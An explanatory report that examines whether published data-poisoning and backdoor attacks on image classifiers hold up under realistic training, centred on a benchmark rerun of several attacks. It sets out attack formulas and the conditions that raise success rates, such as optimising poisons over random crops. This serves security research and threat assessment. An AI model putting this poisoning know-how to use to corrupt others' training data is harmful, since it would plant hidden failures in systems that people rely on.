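# Do published backdoor and data poisoning results overstate real-world effectiveness?

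## What do poisoning and backdoor papers measure?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering some of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. A model learns its behaviour from examples. To train an image classifier, for instance, a program shows it thousands of pictures, each with a label such as "frog" or "truck", and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. Anyone who can add or change training examples therefore gains some influence over the finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

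Attackers have had more opportunity to poison training data as training sets have grown. Developers now collect much of their data automatically from the web, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how an outsider can leave corrupted files online for a data-gathering bot to pick up. Since 2017 researchers have published a long series of attacks on neural networks, the layered models behind modern image and language systems, and many of them report success almost every time. How well these results apply to a company's own model depends on what the researchers counted as success and on the conditions they set.

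### Kinds of attack

The oldest poisoning attacks made a model worse at everything, which a victim who monitors accuracy will usually notice. Later attacks are mostly designed to keep the model's general performance normal and make it go wrong only where the attacker wants.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger (a pattern, phrase or object). *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign with a special sticker for a speed-limit sign. In the basic version of the attack, the attacker adds the trigger to ordinary pictures and gives them all the same chosen label. The rest of each picture contradicts that label, so only the trigger predicts it, and the network learns to rely on the trigger. After training, the attacker must also get the trigger into the model's input. According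 to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input.

Targeted poisoning, also called triggerless poisoning, makes the model misclassify one chosen, unaltered test input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit that email, but can send its own emails to people in the organisation that uses the filter and wait for those emails to enter the training data.

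In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep labels that look correct to a human. For example, an attacker might alter the pixels of a frog picture labeled "frog" so that a model trained on it mistakes one particular airplane for a frog. Clean-label attacks are realistic because many attackers can't choose the labels. Anybody can submit a file to a malware database, but anti-virus software may decide how to label it. Both targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks can be clean-label, though clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with incorrect labels. To keep the alterations hard to see, researchers often set a perturbation bound, written ε, which is the most any pixel can change on a scale of 0 to 255.

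It is not obvious how a correctly labelled frog could affect an airplane. Shafahi and colleagues produce the poisoned image p by solving

p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target (the airplane), b is an ordinary "base" image (a frog), and f(x) is the network's internal description of an image x, the list of numbers it computes just before its final decision. The left term moves the poison p towards the airplane in that internal description. The right term keeps its pixels close to the frog's, and β sets the balance between the two. When the victim trains on p with the label "frog", the boundary between frogs and airplanes shifts to put p on the frog side. Because the airplane is close to p in the internal description, it can end up on the frog side too.

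### Success rate, clean accuracy and poison rate

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attacked model does what the attacker wanted, but what counts as an attempt varies. For a backdoor, researchers can train one poisoned model, add the trigger to many test images and count how many the model puts in the attacker's class. Targeted poisoning aims to make the model misclassify one image, so each trained model gives a single yes or no. To get a percentage, researchers have to repeat the whole attack, with new poison and a newly trained victim each time. An ASR of 90% may therefore mean that one model misclassified nine in ten images containing the trigger, or that the attack worked on nine in ten separately trained models. Even a backdoor ASR measured on thousands of images may partly reflect chance, because another training run on the same poisoned data might have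 given a different result.

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, without any trigger. A drop in clean accuracy can reveal an attack, so papers report it next to ASR. It fell by less than 1% in Gu and colleagues' work on traffic signs, and by an average of 0.2%, from 99.5%, in the main experiment of Shafahi and colleagues.

Poison rate is the percentage of training examples that are poisoned. Much of the research on images uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images in ten classes. An attacker who alters 500 of them has a poison rate of 1%, but if all 500 are frogs, the attacker has altered 10% of the 5,000 frog images. In a training set of 2,500 images, a 1% rate is only 25 images. Readers therefore can't tell from the poison rate alone how much work the attacker had to do or what share of the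 attacked class was poisoned.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Every experiment involves assumptions about what the attacker can do. The weakest attacker can only supply data, for example by posting pictures online, submitting files to a database or sending emails that a filter later trains on. If the attacker also knows nothing about the victim's model, researchers call the setting black-box.

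In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the victim's model. NIST defines it as full knowledge of the training data, the network's design and the training settings, and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge. Papers do not all define these settings the same way. Shafahi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model and its weights but not the training data. They argued that this was reasonable because many developers build on the same few public networks. NIST considers full knowledge a very strong assumption. Researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

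The most powerful attacker runs the training. Gu and colleagues considered a user who sends a network design to an outside company and gets trained weights back. The user accepts the network if its accuracy on private images reaches some threshold. As long as the network meets that threshold, the company can do anything, including adding mislabelled images, changing the training settings or writing the weights by hand. Users who download a ready-made network from an online repository face a similar danger.

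In federated learning, many devices train one model and a server combines their updates. A malicious device fully controls its own data, labels and updates, but it has access to only a small share of the training data and does not know what data the other devices hold.

### How the victim trains

Training from scratch starts from random weights, with the poison present throughout. It takes a lot of data and computing time, so many developers use transfer learning instead. They take a network that somebody else has trained on a large dataset and train it further, or fine-tune it, on their own smaller one. They can adjust every layer (end-to-end fine-tuning) or freeze all but the last, which turns the network's internal description of an input into a decision. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people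 who work with AI, and 48.1% reported fine-tuning models from third parties.

How much of a network is retrained makes a large difference to an attacker. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing network to tell dogs from fish, a single poisoned image caused the intended mistake in all 1,099 trials. When they trained every layer of a different network on CIFAR-10, they needed about 50 poisoned images per attack, and the success rate reached 60% at best. Because the network and dataset also changed, the drop from 100% to 60% doesn't isolate the effect of training the extra layers.

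The paper's visualizations of the network's internal representations suggest why the attack got harder. With the early layers frozen, the poisoned frog stays beside the target airplane, and the decision boundary has to move. When every layer is trained, the network can change the representations themselves. In a test with one poisoned image, it learned to put the poisoned frog back among the other frogs and barely moved the boundary. Even these end-to-end trials began from pretrained weights, so the 60% figure is not a result for training from scratch.

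Poison can also enter one step earlier, through the pretrained network. Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of US traffic signs and then retrained it on Swedish ones. When the trigger was present, the new classifier's accuracy was 25% lower on average, although the Swedish training data contained no poison.

### Why the size of the danger matters

Companies worry about poisoning. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft team (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) asked 28 organisations to pick the one attack on machine learning that would affect them most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes. Model stealing, in which an outsider copies a proprietary model, got 6, and backdoored models, listed separately, got 4. (The published counts add up to 29, not 28.) The team thought the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had manipulated, might explain the result,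 and an interviewee at a financial technology firm mentioned Tay as the thing to avoid.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites this survey as evidence that companies are "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning. Poisoning led by 10 votes to 6, which is weak evidence for that claim. The sample included no startups, 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, and most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe. The question was also about how much harm an attack would do, so the answers don't estimate how likely one is. One security analyst told the interviewers that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" compared with phishing and malware.

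*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later quantitative survey, found instances of poisoning in practice. But of the 25 organisations that gave Siva Kumar and colleagues a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems, and only 6 of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. Organisations like these have little experience of their own against which to check published success rates. If they take the rates at face value, they may assign scarce staff to an attack that would fail against them, and if they dismiss the whole literature, they may miss one that would work.

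### How a result can overstate the danger

A published success rate can exceed what a real attacker would achieve because the measurement is unreliable, the test setup is unlike real training, or the attacker in the experiment has access that real attackers lack. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

Unreliable measurement is largely due to the compute that testing requires. Each trial of a targeted attack needs new poison and another round of training, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found papers that had used one pretrained model for every experiment or tested against a single target image. If an attack works in nine trials out of ten, another ten trials could easily produce six or seven successes. More trials would reduce that uncertainty, but they would not help if the researchers had picked a pair of classes that the network easily confuses.

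The 100% success rate that Shafahi and colleagues obtained on dogs and fish comes from 1,099 trials, which is plenty, but the setup limits what it shows. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images to fit, so the network was certain to fit every image, including the poisoned one. They noted this and warned that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning. Goldblum and colleagues describe a similar case with Fawkes, a tool that alters people's photographs so that face-recognition systems cannot match them. It worked against classifiers that its designers had trained on small image collections, but other researchers later found it ineffective against real-world systems.

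Access is harder to judge because it depends on the victim. Of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed, 71.6% said that third parties could not reach their training data, which rules out attacks that rewrite the dataset directly. This supports the complaint that researchers assume attackers have too much access. However, more than 40% of that group took some of their data from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before the company collected it.

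An experiment can fall short in any of these respects and still be sound as a proof of concept. Gu and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a network that passes its accuracy test. They measured their success rates for an attacker who controls training, so those rates don't carry over to a stranger posting pictures on the web. It took a separate experiment, by Chen and colleagues in the same year, to show that backdoors also work without any access to the training process, and with far fewer poisoned examples.

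Schwarzschild and colleagues, who reran several image attacks under one shared setup, also credit the original papers with great value as prototypes. A disappointing rerun shows only that a particular attack failed under particular conditions. An attacker could develop a better one, and Goldblum and colleagues describe continuing work on poisons that remain effective across a wide range of training settings.

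## What happened when image attacks were rerun under one shared setup?

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues published a rerun of four image attacks under shared conditions. Two of them, feature collision and convex polytope, are targeted attacks. The other two, the clean-label backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor, use a small patch as the trigger. Their designers presented all four as clean-label. Tom Goldstein, one of the five researchers behind the rerun, had co-written the papers that introduced the two targeted attacks, so the team was partly checking its own work.

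### The four attacks

Feature collision is the "poison frogs" attack of Shafahi and colleagues. It brings a frog picture close to the target airplane in the network's internal description. The original formula penalises large changes to the frog picture but sets no hard limit on them. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested a version with a limit:

p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖²  subject to  ‖x − b‖∞ ≤ ε

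The symbols f, t, b and p mean the same as in the original formula. The expression ‖x − b‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so no pixel value can change by more than ε.

To attack models in which every layer is retrained, Shafahi and colleagues made about 50 poisons from different frog pictures and blended the target airplane image into each at up to 30% opacity.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the convex polytope attack for attackers who cannot see the victim's network. Two networks represent the same picture differently, so a poison close to the target in one network may be far from it in another. The attack therefore has the easier goal of surrounding the target with several poisons, so that the target's internal representation is a weighted average of theirs. With only two poisons, the target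 would have to lie on the line between them.

Zhu and colleagues proved that if the poisons surround the target, any linear classifier that puts all the poisons in one class must put the target in that class too. This is because the region a linear classifier assigns to a class includes everything between the points inside it. The last layer of an image network is a linear classifier, so if the victim trains that layer until it fits every poison, it will also put the target in the poisons' class. To keep the target surrounded in unfamiliar networks, Zhu and colleagues optimised the poisons against as many as 18 substitute networks at once. They reported success rates above 50% on networks they had no access to, at a poison rate of 1%.

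In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker alters each picture to make its true class hard for a network to recognise, then adds a small patch. The labels are still correct, but because the rest of the picture is now a poor guide to the label, the patch is the easiest thing for the network to learn. Later the attacker puts the patch on a picture from another class to make the network misclassify it.

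The hidden-trigger backdoor keeps the patch out of the training data. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call cats dogs. The attacker slightly alters dog pictures until the network's internal representation of them matches that of cat pictures with the patch. A person checking the data sees ordinary dogs labeled "dog". The network learns to associate that representation with "dog", so it can mistake a cat for a dog when the attacker adds the patch.

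### Recreating the original results

The original papers tested each attack with its own network, dataset size and training procedure, so the published success rates were not comparable. Schwarzschild and colleagues first rebuilt one of each attack's main original setups on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Victim network | What the victim trains | ε | Recreated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
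| Feature collision | 50 | AlexNet variant | every layer, on all of CIFAR-10 | no limit | 92% |
| Convex polytope | 5 | ResNet-18 | last layer, on 500 images | 25.5 | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | narrow ResNet | from scratch, on all of CIFAR-10 | 16 | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | AlexNet variant | last layer, on all of CIFAR-10 | 16 | 69% |

AlexNet is an image network from 2012. ResNet-18 is a later, 18-layer network that is much more common in practice than the other three victim networks. The figures for the hidden-trigger backdoor are less reliable than the rest because an earlier preprint of the rerun gave its success rate as 59%, and the researchers state its ε as 16 in one place and 8 in another.

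Unlike the original studies, the rerun chose its cases at random. For each trial, the researchers drew one of ten trained copies of the network, a target image, a class to make the poisons from, and the images to alter. They averaged 100 trials per experiment. With that many trials, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so gaps of up to about ten points between two of their figures may well be due to chance.

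The rerun's feature collision baseline is surprisingly high, at 92%. Shafahi and colleagues had reported about 60% with 50 poisons when the victim retrained every layer, and 53% for randomly chosen airplanes. The rerun let the victim fine-tune for 20 passes over the data instead of 10, which may explain some of the gap. Some of the later drops are therefore measured from a higher success rate than Shafahi and colleagues reported.

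### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed the recreated setups one component at a time to bring them closer to what a real developer would use. The success rates were as follows.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreated original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% or 19% | 1% | 11% |
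| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (same setup) | 80% | 18% |
| ε of 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 56% |
| Network pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's architecture unknown | 4% | 16% | 86% (same setup) | 2% |
| Target picture flipped | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

None of the recreated setups used data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training pictures, such as crops and flips, each time the network sees them. Augmentation is standard practice, and in the researchers' own tests it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 95%. With augmentation added, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. The 19% is doubtful because the main text gives 19.09%, which 100 trials cannot produce, while a table in the appendix gives 12%. Either way, convex polytope lost most of its success.

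Feature collision's 51% success rate is close to what Shafahi and colleagues originally reported. The clean-label backdoor almost stopped working, with a success rate of 1%. However, according to the rerun's tally of earlier experiments, the backdoor's designers had already tested it with data augmentation, so the 1% may not apply to every version of the attack.

That test changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, as well as adding augmentation. Feature collision and convex polytope had originally been tested on victims trained with the Adam optimiser, but the new test used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), by then the usual choice for image networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their earlier preprint, which separates the two changes, supports this conclusion only for convex polytope.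 With augmentation and Adam, feature collision succeeded in 42% of trials and convex polytope in 37%. Switching to SGD as well cut convex polytope to 12%, but feature collision rose to 51%, a difference small enough to be chance.

For some attacks, the choice of network mattered more than augmentation. Against ResNet-18, the success rate fell to 4% for feature collision and 18% for the hidden-trigger backdoor, but was still 80% for the clean-label backdoor. Both weakened attacks had been tested on variants of AlexNet, which few developers would still use.

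The limit on pixel changes also had uneven effects. Some of the "clean" poisons were visibly altered. One feature collision poison, made from a cat image, was unrecognisable, and convex polytope's original bound let every pixel move by a tenth of its full range. Under a bound of 8 out of 255, which is common in research on image manipulation, feature collision fell to 7% and the clean-label backdoor to 10%. Convex polytope went from 88% to 80% and the hidden-trigger backdoor from 59% (the preprint's baseline) to 56%. Both of these differences are within the range of chance, so the preprint's results don't support its claim that the bound significantly weakened every attack.

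One realistic change helped the attacker. Feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor came from papers on transfer learning. Schwarzschild and colleagues objected that in the original tests the victim's fine-tuning images came from the same data as the pretraining images. They were right about feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor, but only half right about convex polytope. Zhu and colleagues pretrained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and took the 500 fine-tuning images from another 2,000 that they had held back, so the network had already seen the ten classes but not those images.

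For a cleaner test, the rerun pretrained networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Convex polytope then succeeded in every trial. Feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor scored 16% and 25%, far below their baselines, but this test also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18. Both did somewhat better than the 4% and 18% they scored against ordinary ResNet-18 victims, although the hidden-trigger backdoor's gain is small enough to be chance. A more realistic test does not always make an attack look weaker, and the other results should not reassure a developer who fine-tunes a borrowed network.

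Most of the attacks rarely succeeded when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture. Success rates were 4% for feature collision, 16% for convex polytope and 2% for the hidden-trigger backdoor. The clean-label backdoor stayed at 86%, but only because its baseline already used different networks for the attacker and the victim.

The 16% for convex polytope is an unfair measure of that attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that the original work on these three attacks had not considered unknown victims, but Zhu and colleagues built convex polytope for that case, relying mainly on 18 substitute networks to make it work. The rerun prepared its poisons on a single ResNet-18 and tested them on MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, so it left out the part that was supposed to make the attack transfer.

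Targeted attacks also depend on the exact picture. The attacker prepares the poisons for one photograph, but someone who wants a camera to miss a particular car cannot know which image the camera will take. CIFAR-10 has no second photographs of its objects, so the researchers tested the attacks on a left-to-right flip of the target picture. The success rate fell to 7% for feature collision and 40% for convex polytope. Because a mirror image is a mild change, the researchers treated these rates as an upper limit on success with a new photograph.

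Backdoor success rates also varied with the patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell to 20% when the patch was 3×3 pixels instead of 8×8. The clean-label backdoor's rose from 86% with a 3×3 patch to 100% with an 8×8 patch, which covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image. When the researchers gave each attack the other's patch design, resized to fit, the hidden-trigger backdoor still worked in 51% of trials and the clean-label backdoor in 2%. Comparing the results in the two attacks' original papers would therefore compare their patches as much as their methods.

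### The same poison rate in datasets of different sizes

Researchers usually state an attacker's budget as a poison rate. To test whether the rate alone is enough, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% and varied the training set from 500 images with 5 poisons to 50,000 images with 500 poisons.

As the dataset grew from 500 to 50,000 images at the same poison rate, convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%. Convex polytope therefore looks about twice as effective as feature collision on the smallest dataset but only a third as effective on the largest. The clean-label backdoor stayed below 10% up to 200 poisons in 20,000 images, then climbed to 30%, 68% and 92%. The hidden-trigger backdoor rose from 26% to 62% and ended at 53%.

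These tests kept each attack in its own recreated setup, so the victims differed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same kind of victim for every attack, the curves changed shape again. Convex polytope's success rate peaked at 33% with 25 poisons in 2,500 images and fell to 4% with 500 in 50,000. Feature collision's varied between 2% and 23% with no clear trend. The researchers concluded that attack strength does not scale with dataset size in any general way. So a developer can't use the success rate from poisoning 1% of a small dataset to predict the effect of poisoning 1% of a large one, which could be higher or lower depending on the attack.

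### The common benchmark

The final step was to put every attack through identical tests. All of them got the same 100 random combinations of target and poison images, an ε of 8 and a patch of at most 5×5 pixels. There were two kinds of test on CIFAR-10:

- For transfer learning, the victim took a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the white-box case the attacker had the exact network, a ResNet-18. In the black-box case the victims were two networks with other designs, MobileNetV2 and VGG11.
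- For training from scratch, the victim used all 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and the score is an average over the three architectures.

The published benchmark also has tests on TinyImageNet, which contains somewhat larger images in 200 classes. It includes two newer attacks that the preprint had left out. Bullseye Polytope refines convex polytope by trying to put the target in the middle of the enclosed region instead of anywhere inside it. Witches' Brew, designed for training from scratch, chooses poisons whose effect on the network's weights imitates that of training on the target with the wrong label.

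The success rates below are percentages.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 16 or 22 | 3.5 or 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 or 32 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 24 or 33 | 4.5 or 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
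| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 3 or 5 | 3.5 or 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 2 or 10 | 4 or 9.5 | 1.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

In cells with two numbers, the first comes from the paper's appendix and the second from the leaderboard that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues keep on the benchmark's website. Most of the differences are small, but feature collision against unknown networks on TinyImageNet scores 2% in the paper and 32% on the site. The 32% is probably an error, since the site's other scores against unknown networks are all 10.5% or lower. The researchers also report an average of 2.7% for the hidden-trigger backdoor when networks are trained from scratch, but their three results (0%, 4% and 1%) average 1.7%.

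Many of these scores are no better than chance. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the 2,500 clean images got about 80% of test pictures right. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would put a picture into any particular wrong class about 2% of the time. The two backdoors, at 2% or 3% in the paper's white-box column, did about as well as no attack, as did all four of the original attacks on networks trained from scratch.

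Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% on TinyImageNet under the same pixel limit, augmentation and small poison budget under which the other attacks had failed. This rules out the explanation that ordinary training practices protect a fine-tuned network. But the attacker needed to know the network. Against unknown architectures, the success rates were 8.5% and 10.5%, about a tenth of the white-box rates.

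Knowing the victim's architecture isn't enough for these attacks to work well. In the preprint, convex polytope's success rate fell from 24% to 7%, and feature collision's from 16% to 7%, when poisons made on one ResNet-18 were tested on another with different weights. An attacker apparently needs the exact weights the victim starts from. Those weights are available when a developer fine-tunes a popular public network, which is how Shafahi and colleagues defended their white-box assumption, but developers who pretrain their own network and keep it private are much less exposed.

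Witches' Brew worked on 26% of networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and 32% on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is an average of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Bullseye Polytope reached 44% from scratch on TinyImageNet, but the reported standard errors of about ten points are consistent with only 25 trials, so it is not clear that it beat Witches' Brew. Both attacks' scores still show that poisoning can work on networks trained from scratch under the benchmark's conditions, where the first four attacks failed.

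### How much the attacker's budget changes the result

The low scores of the older attacks also depend on the budget of 25 poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 transfer test with 50, 100 and 250 poisons in the same 2,500 images. Feature collision's score rose to 23%, 59% and 93% in the white-box case. Convex polytope's score rose more slowly, to 49% with 250 poisons, and the scores of the two backdoors barely changed.

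Black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know the victim network, succeeded more often when the attacker prepared the poisons on several networks at once, as Zhu and colleagues had done for convex polytope. With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded in 69% of black-box trials when the attacker used several networks, compared with 17% when the attacker used one. For convex polytope, the success rate was 37% with several networks and 5% with one.

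The 250 poisons all come from one class, and each class had only 250 images in this test. Few real attackers could alter as many images as a whole class contains. But with that many poisons, feature collision scores 69% on networks the attacker has never seen, compared with 3.5% to 7% in the main table under the same pixel limit.

The multi-network tests also overturned an earlier ranking. Zhu and colleagues had found convex polytope much more successful than feature collision, which never passed 50% in their tests on unfamiliar networks. According to the rerun, that comparison held convex polytope to a firm pixel limit but feature collision only to its original penalty. With both under the same limit, convex polytope still led at 25 poisons, 12.5% to 6% in the black-box tests, but feature collision overtook it at 100 and 250.

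### Two versions of the conclusion

The published paper draws more cautious conclusions than the preprint from largely the same experiments. The preprint's abstract calls the impressive results of poisoning papers "in large part, artifacts of inconsistent experimental design" and says existing methods "fail in realistic settings". Its closing section says many of the attacks pose no practical threat. In the published abstract, Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear exactly how dangerous poisoning methods are" and that existing methods "may not generalize to realistic settings".

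The milder wording fits the evidence better. By the time of publication, the benchmark included an attack that succeeded in 85% and 100% of white-box trials under the researchers' own stricter conditions, so "fail in realistic settings" would have been false as a general statement. Even for the original four attacks, the claim holds only in some settings. Success rates for feature collision and both backdoors collapsed in the transfer benchmark, but convex polytope had succeeded in every trial when the researchers changed only its pretraining data, to CIFAR-100. The preprint's other criticism, that inconsistent setups made published comparisons unreliable, still holds in full. The patch sizes, the dataset sizes and the reversal between feature collision and convex polytope all support it.

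Most of the rerun's limits make attacks look weaker than they would be if a determined attacker used them. The researchers changed the victim's side of each experiment and report no retuning of the attacks. Feature collision, for example, was tested on ResNet-18 with settings that its designers had developed on a small AlexNet variant. A real attacker who got 4% success would try other settings. The results for larger patches, bigger budgets and multi-network poisons suggest that adjusting the attacks could often have improved them. A low score in the one-change tests is good evidence that the published attack works poorly when copied unmodified, but much weaker evidence that the idea behind it cannot work.

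The benchmark favors attackers by giving them the exact target image in every test and the victim's exact starting weights in the white-box test. Schwarzschild and colleagues had themselves found that flipping the target image cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, but the benchmark does not include a flipped target.

The tests covered a narrow range of images and networks. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels square and TinyImageNet images are 64, while many practical systems use far larger ones. All the networks are convolutional, and none is large by current standards. Witches' Brew's success rate ranged from 8% to 45% across three architectures, so an average can depend heavily on which networks the researchers pick.

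The benchmark does not include newer attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues invited others to submit new methods and asked them to post their poisoned images publicly so that anyone could check the scores, but in June 2026 the leaderboard still listed the same six attacks as in 2021.

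## Why does data augmentation weaken some poisons and not others?

Data augmentation weakens poisons whose effect depends on exact pixel values. It usually has less effect on poisons that repeat one simple pattern across many pictures. Convex polytope, for example, depends on exact pixels, and random crops and flips alone cut its success by more than half in the shared rerun.

An attacker who ignores augmentation optimises a poison on one fixed version of the picture, for example by adjusting a frog's pixels until the network represents it much like the target airplane. These adjustments only work in combination and in the right places. When the victim's program shifts or mirrors the poisoned frog, the values at almost every input position change. The network still recognises the frog because it has learned from frogs in many positions, but the attacker never tested the adjustments in the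 new position, and the representation can drift away from the airplane's. Over dozens of passes through the data, the victim trains mostly on versions of the poison that the attacker never prepared.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, directly measured how much augmentation weakened their attack. They prepared poisons on unaugmented CIFAR-10 images, altered 1% of the training set with an ε of 16, and trained the victim models from scratch. The attack succeeded every time when the victims did not augment their data and 32.5% of the time when they did. Each figure covers ten random target cases, with eight newly trained victims per case. The standard error on the 32.5% is about 12 points, so the drop is clear but its size is uncertain.

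### Triggers that survive crops and flips

In a basic backdoor, the patch is the only feature the network can use to predict the wrong label. Shifting the image moves the patch with it, and a mirrored patch is still distinctive, so the network can still use the patch on nearly every training pass. Augmentation can prevent this only by cutting the patch off or distorting it beyond recognition.

Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, used an even simpler trigger. They rotated some training pictures by 45 degrees and relabeled them all as one class. The CIFAR-10 models they attacked also trained with random flips and shifts, but still put 100% of rotated test pictures in the attacker's class. Clean accuracy was 94.7%, against 94.4% without the attack. This is an easier case for the attacker than a small patch, because a rotation affects the whole picture and a crop can't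 cut it off.

Changed-label triggers also survived augmentation in a study of brain signals. *Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) attacked networks that classify electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. The attack added a faint pulse, repeated once a second, to 5% of the training recordings and changed their labels. On four datasets, the study tested four kinds of augmentation: adding noise, multiplying the signal, shifting its frequencies and weakening some channels. On one dataset, the attack on a network called EEGNet had an ASR of 83% without augmentation and between 77% and 82% with it. Jiang and colleagues concluded that augmentation generally had no significant defensive effect.

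Their conclusion comes from a setup that favoured the attacker. The victims trained on the original poisoned recordings as well as the augmented ones, so every poison stayed in the data unchanged, whereas image training usually replaces each picture with its augmented version. The attacker also started the pulse at a random moment in each recording, which taught the network to react to it wherever it occurred. Even so, shifting the frequencies cut the attack success rate against a network called DeepCNN from 79% to 49% on one dataset and from 62% to 34% on another.

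Simple image triggers can lose strength too. In *A Robust Attack* (2025), the attack success rates of three older backdoors, including the patch attack of Gu and colleagues, stayed below 60% for long stretches of training under random combinations of augmentations. A fourth, whose trigger varies by image, stayed around 80%. On CIFAR-10, the best of the older attacks reached only about 43%. The paper promotes a rival attack, so its designers had little reason to tune the older ones, but the results are a reason not to assume that patches are immune to augmentation.

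The clean-label backdoor, which fell to 1% in the shared rerun, combines a patch with pixel changes that hide the picture's true class. Crops and flips may stop those changes from hiding the class while leaving the patch in place. The network could then learn the class from the object again and rely little on the patch. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Poisons optimised over random crops

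An attacker who expects augmentation can prepare for it. Witches' Brew imitates the effect of training on the mislabelled target, and it does so through the gradient. For any training picture, the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the network's weights to reduce the error on that picture. Geiping and colleagues alter correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the target with the wrong label. The attacker minimises

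B(Δ) = 1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖)

with

g_target = ∇L(F(xᵗ, θ), y_adv)  and  g_poison = Σᵢ ∇L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

F, with weights θ, is a network the attacker has trained on clean data, and L is its error. The target picture is xᵗ, and y_adv is the wrong label the attacker wants for it. Each poison is an ordinary picture xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ and a pixel change Δᵢ no larger than ε. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

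Geiping and colleagues proved that if the victim's training gradient stays at less than a right angle to the target gradient and the training steps are small enough, every step that fits the training data also moves the network towards mislabelling the target. The weak point is the assumption that this alignment lasts, because the attacker matches gradients at one setting of the weights, while a victim who trains from scratch passes through many others. The average alignment stayed positive throughout training in a poisoned ResNet-18 but turned negative after the early phase in a clean one.

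To make poisons survive augmentation, the attacker applies a random shift, crop and possibly a flip to each one at every optimisation step, then adjusts the original pixels so that the transformed version has the intended effect. After 250 steps, the pixel changes work across many positions instead of one. Against victims who augmented their data, this raised the success rate from 32.5% to 91.25%. Preparing the poisons on eight networks at once, without random crops, gave 78.75%, but the paper's table marks those victims as not augmenting, so the two figures may not be comparable.

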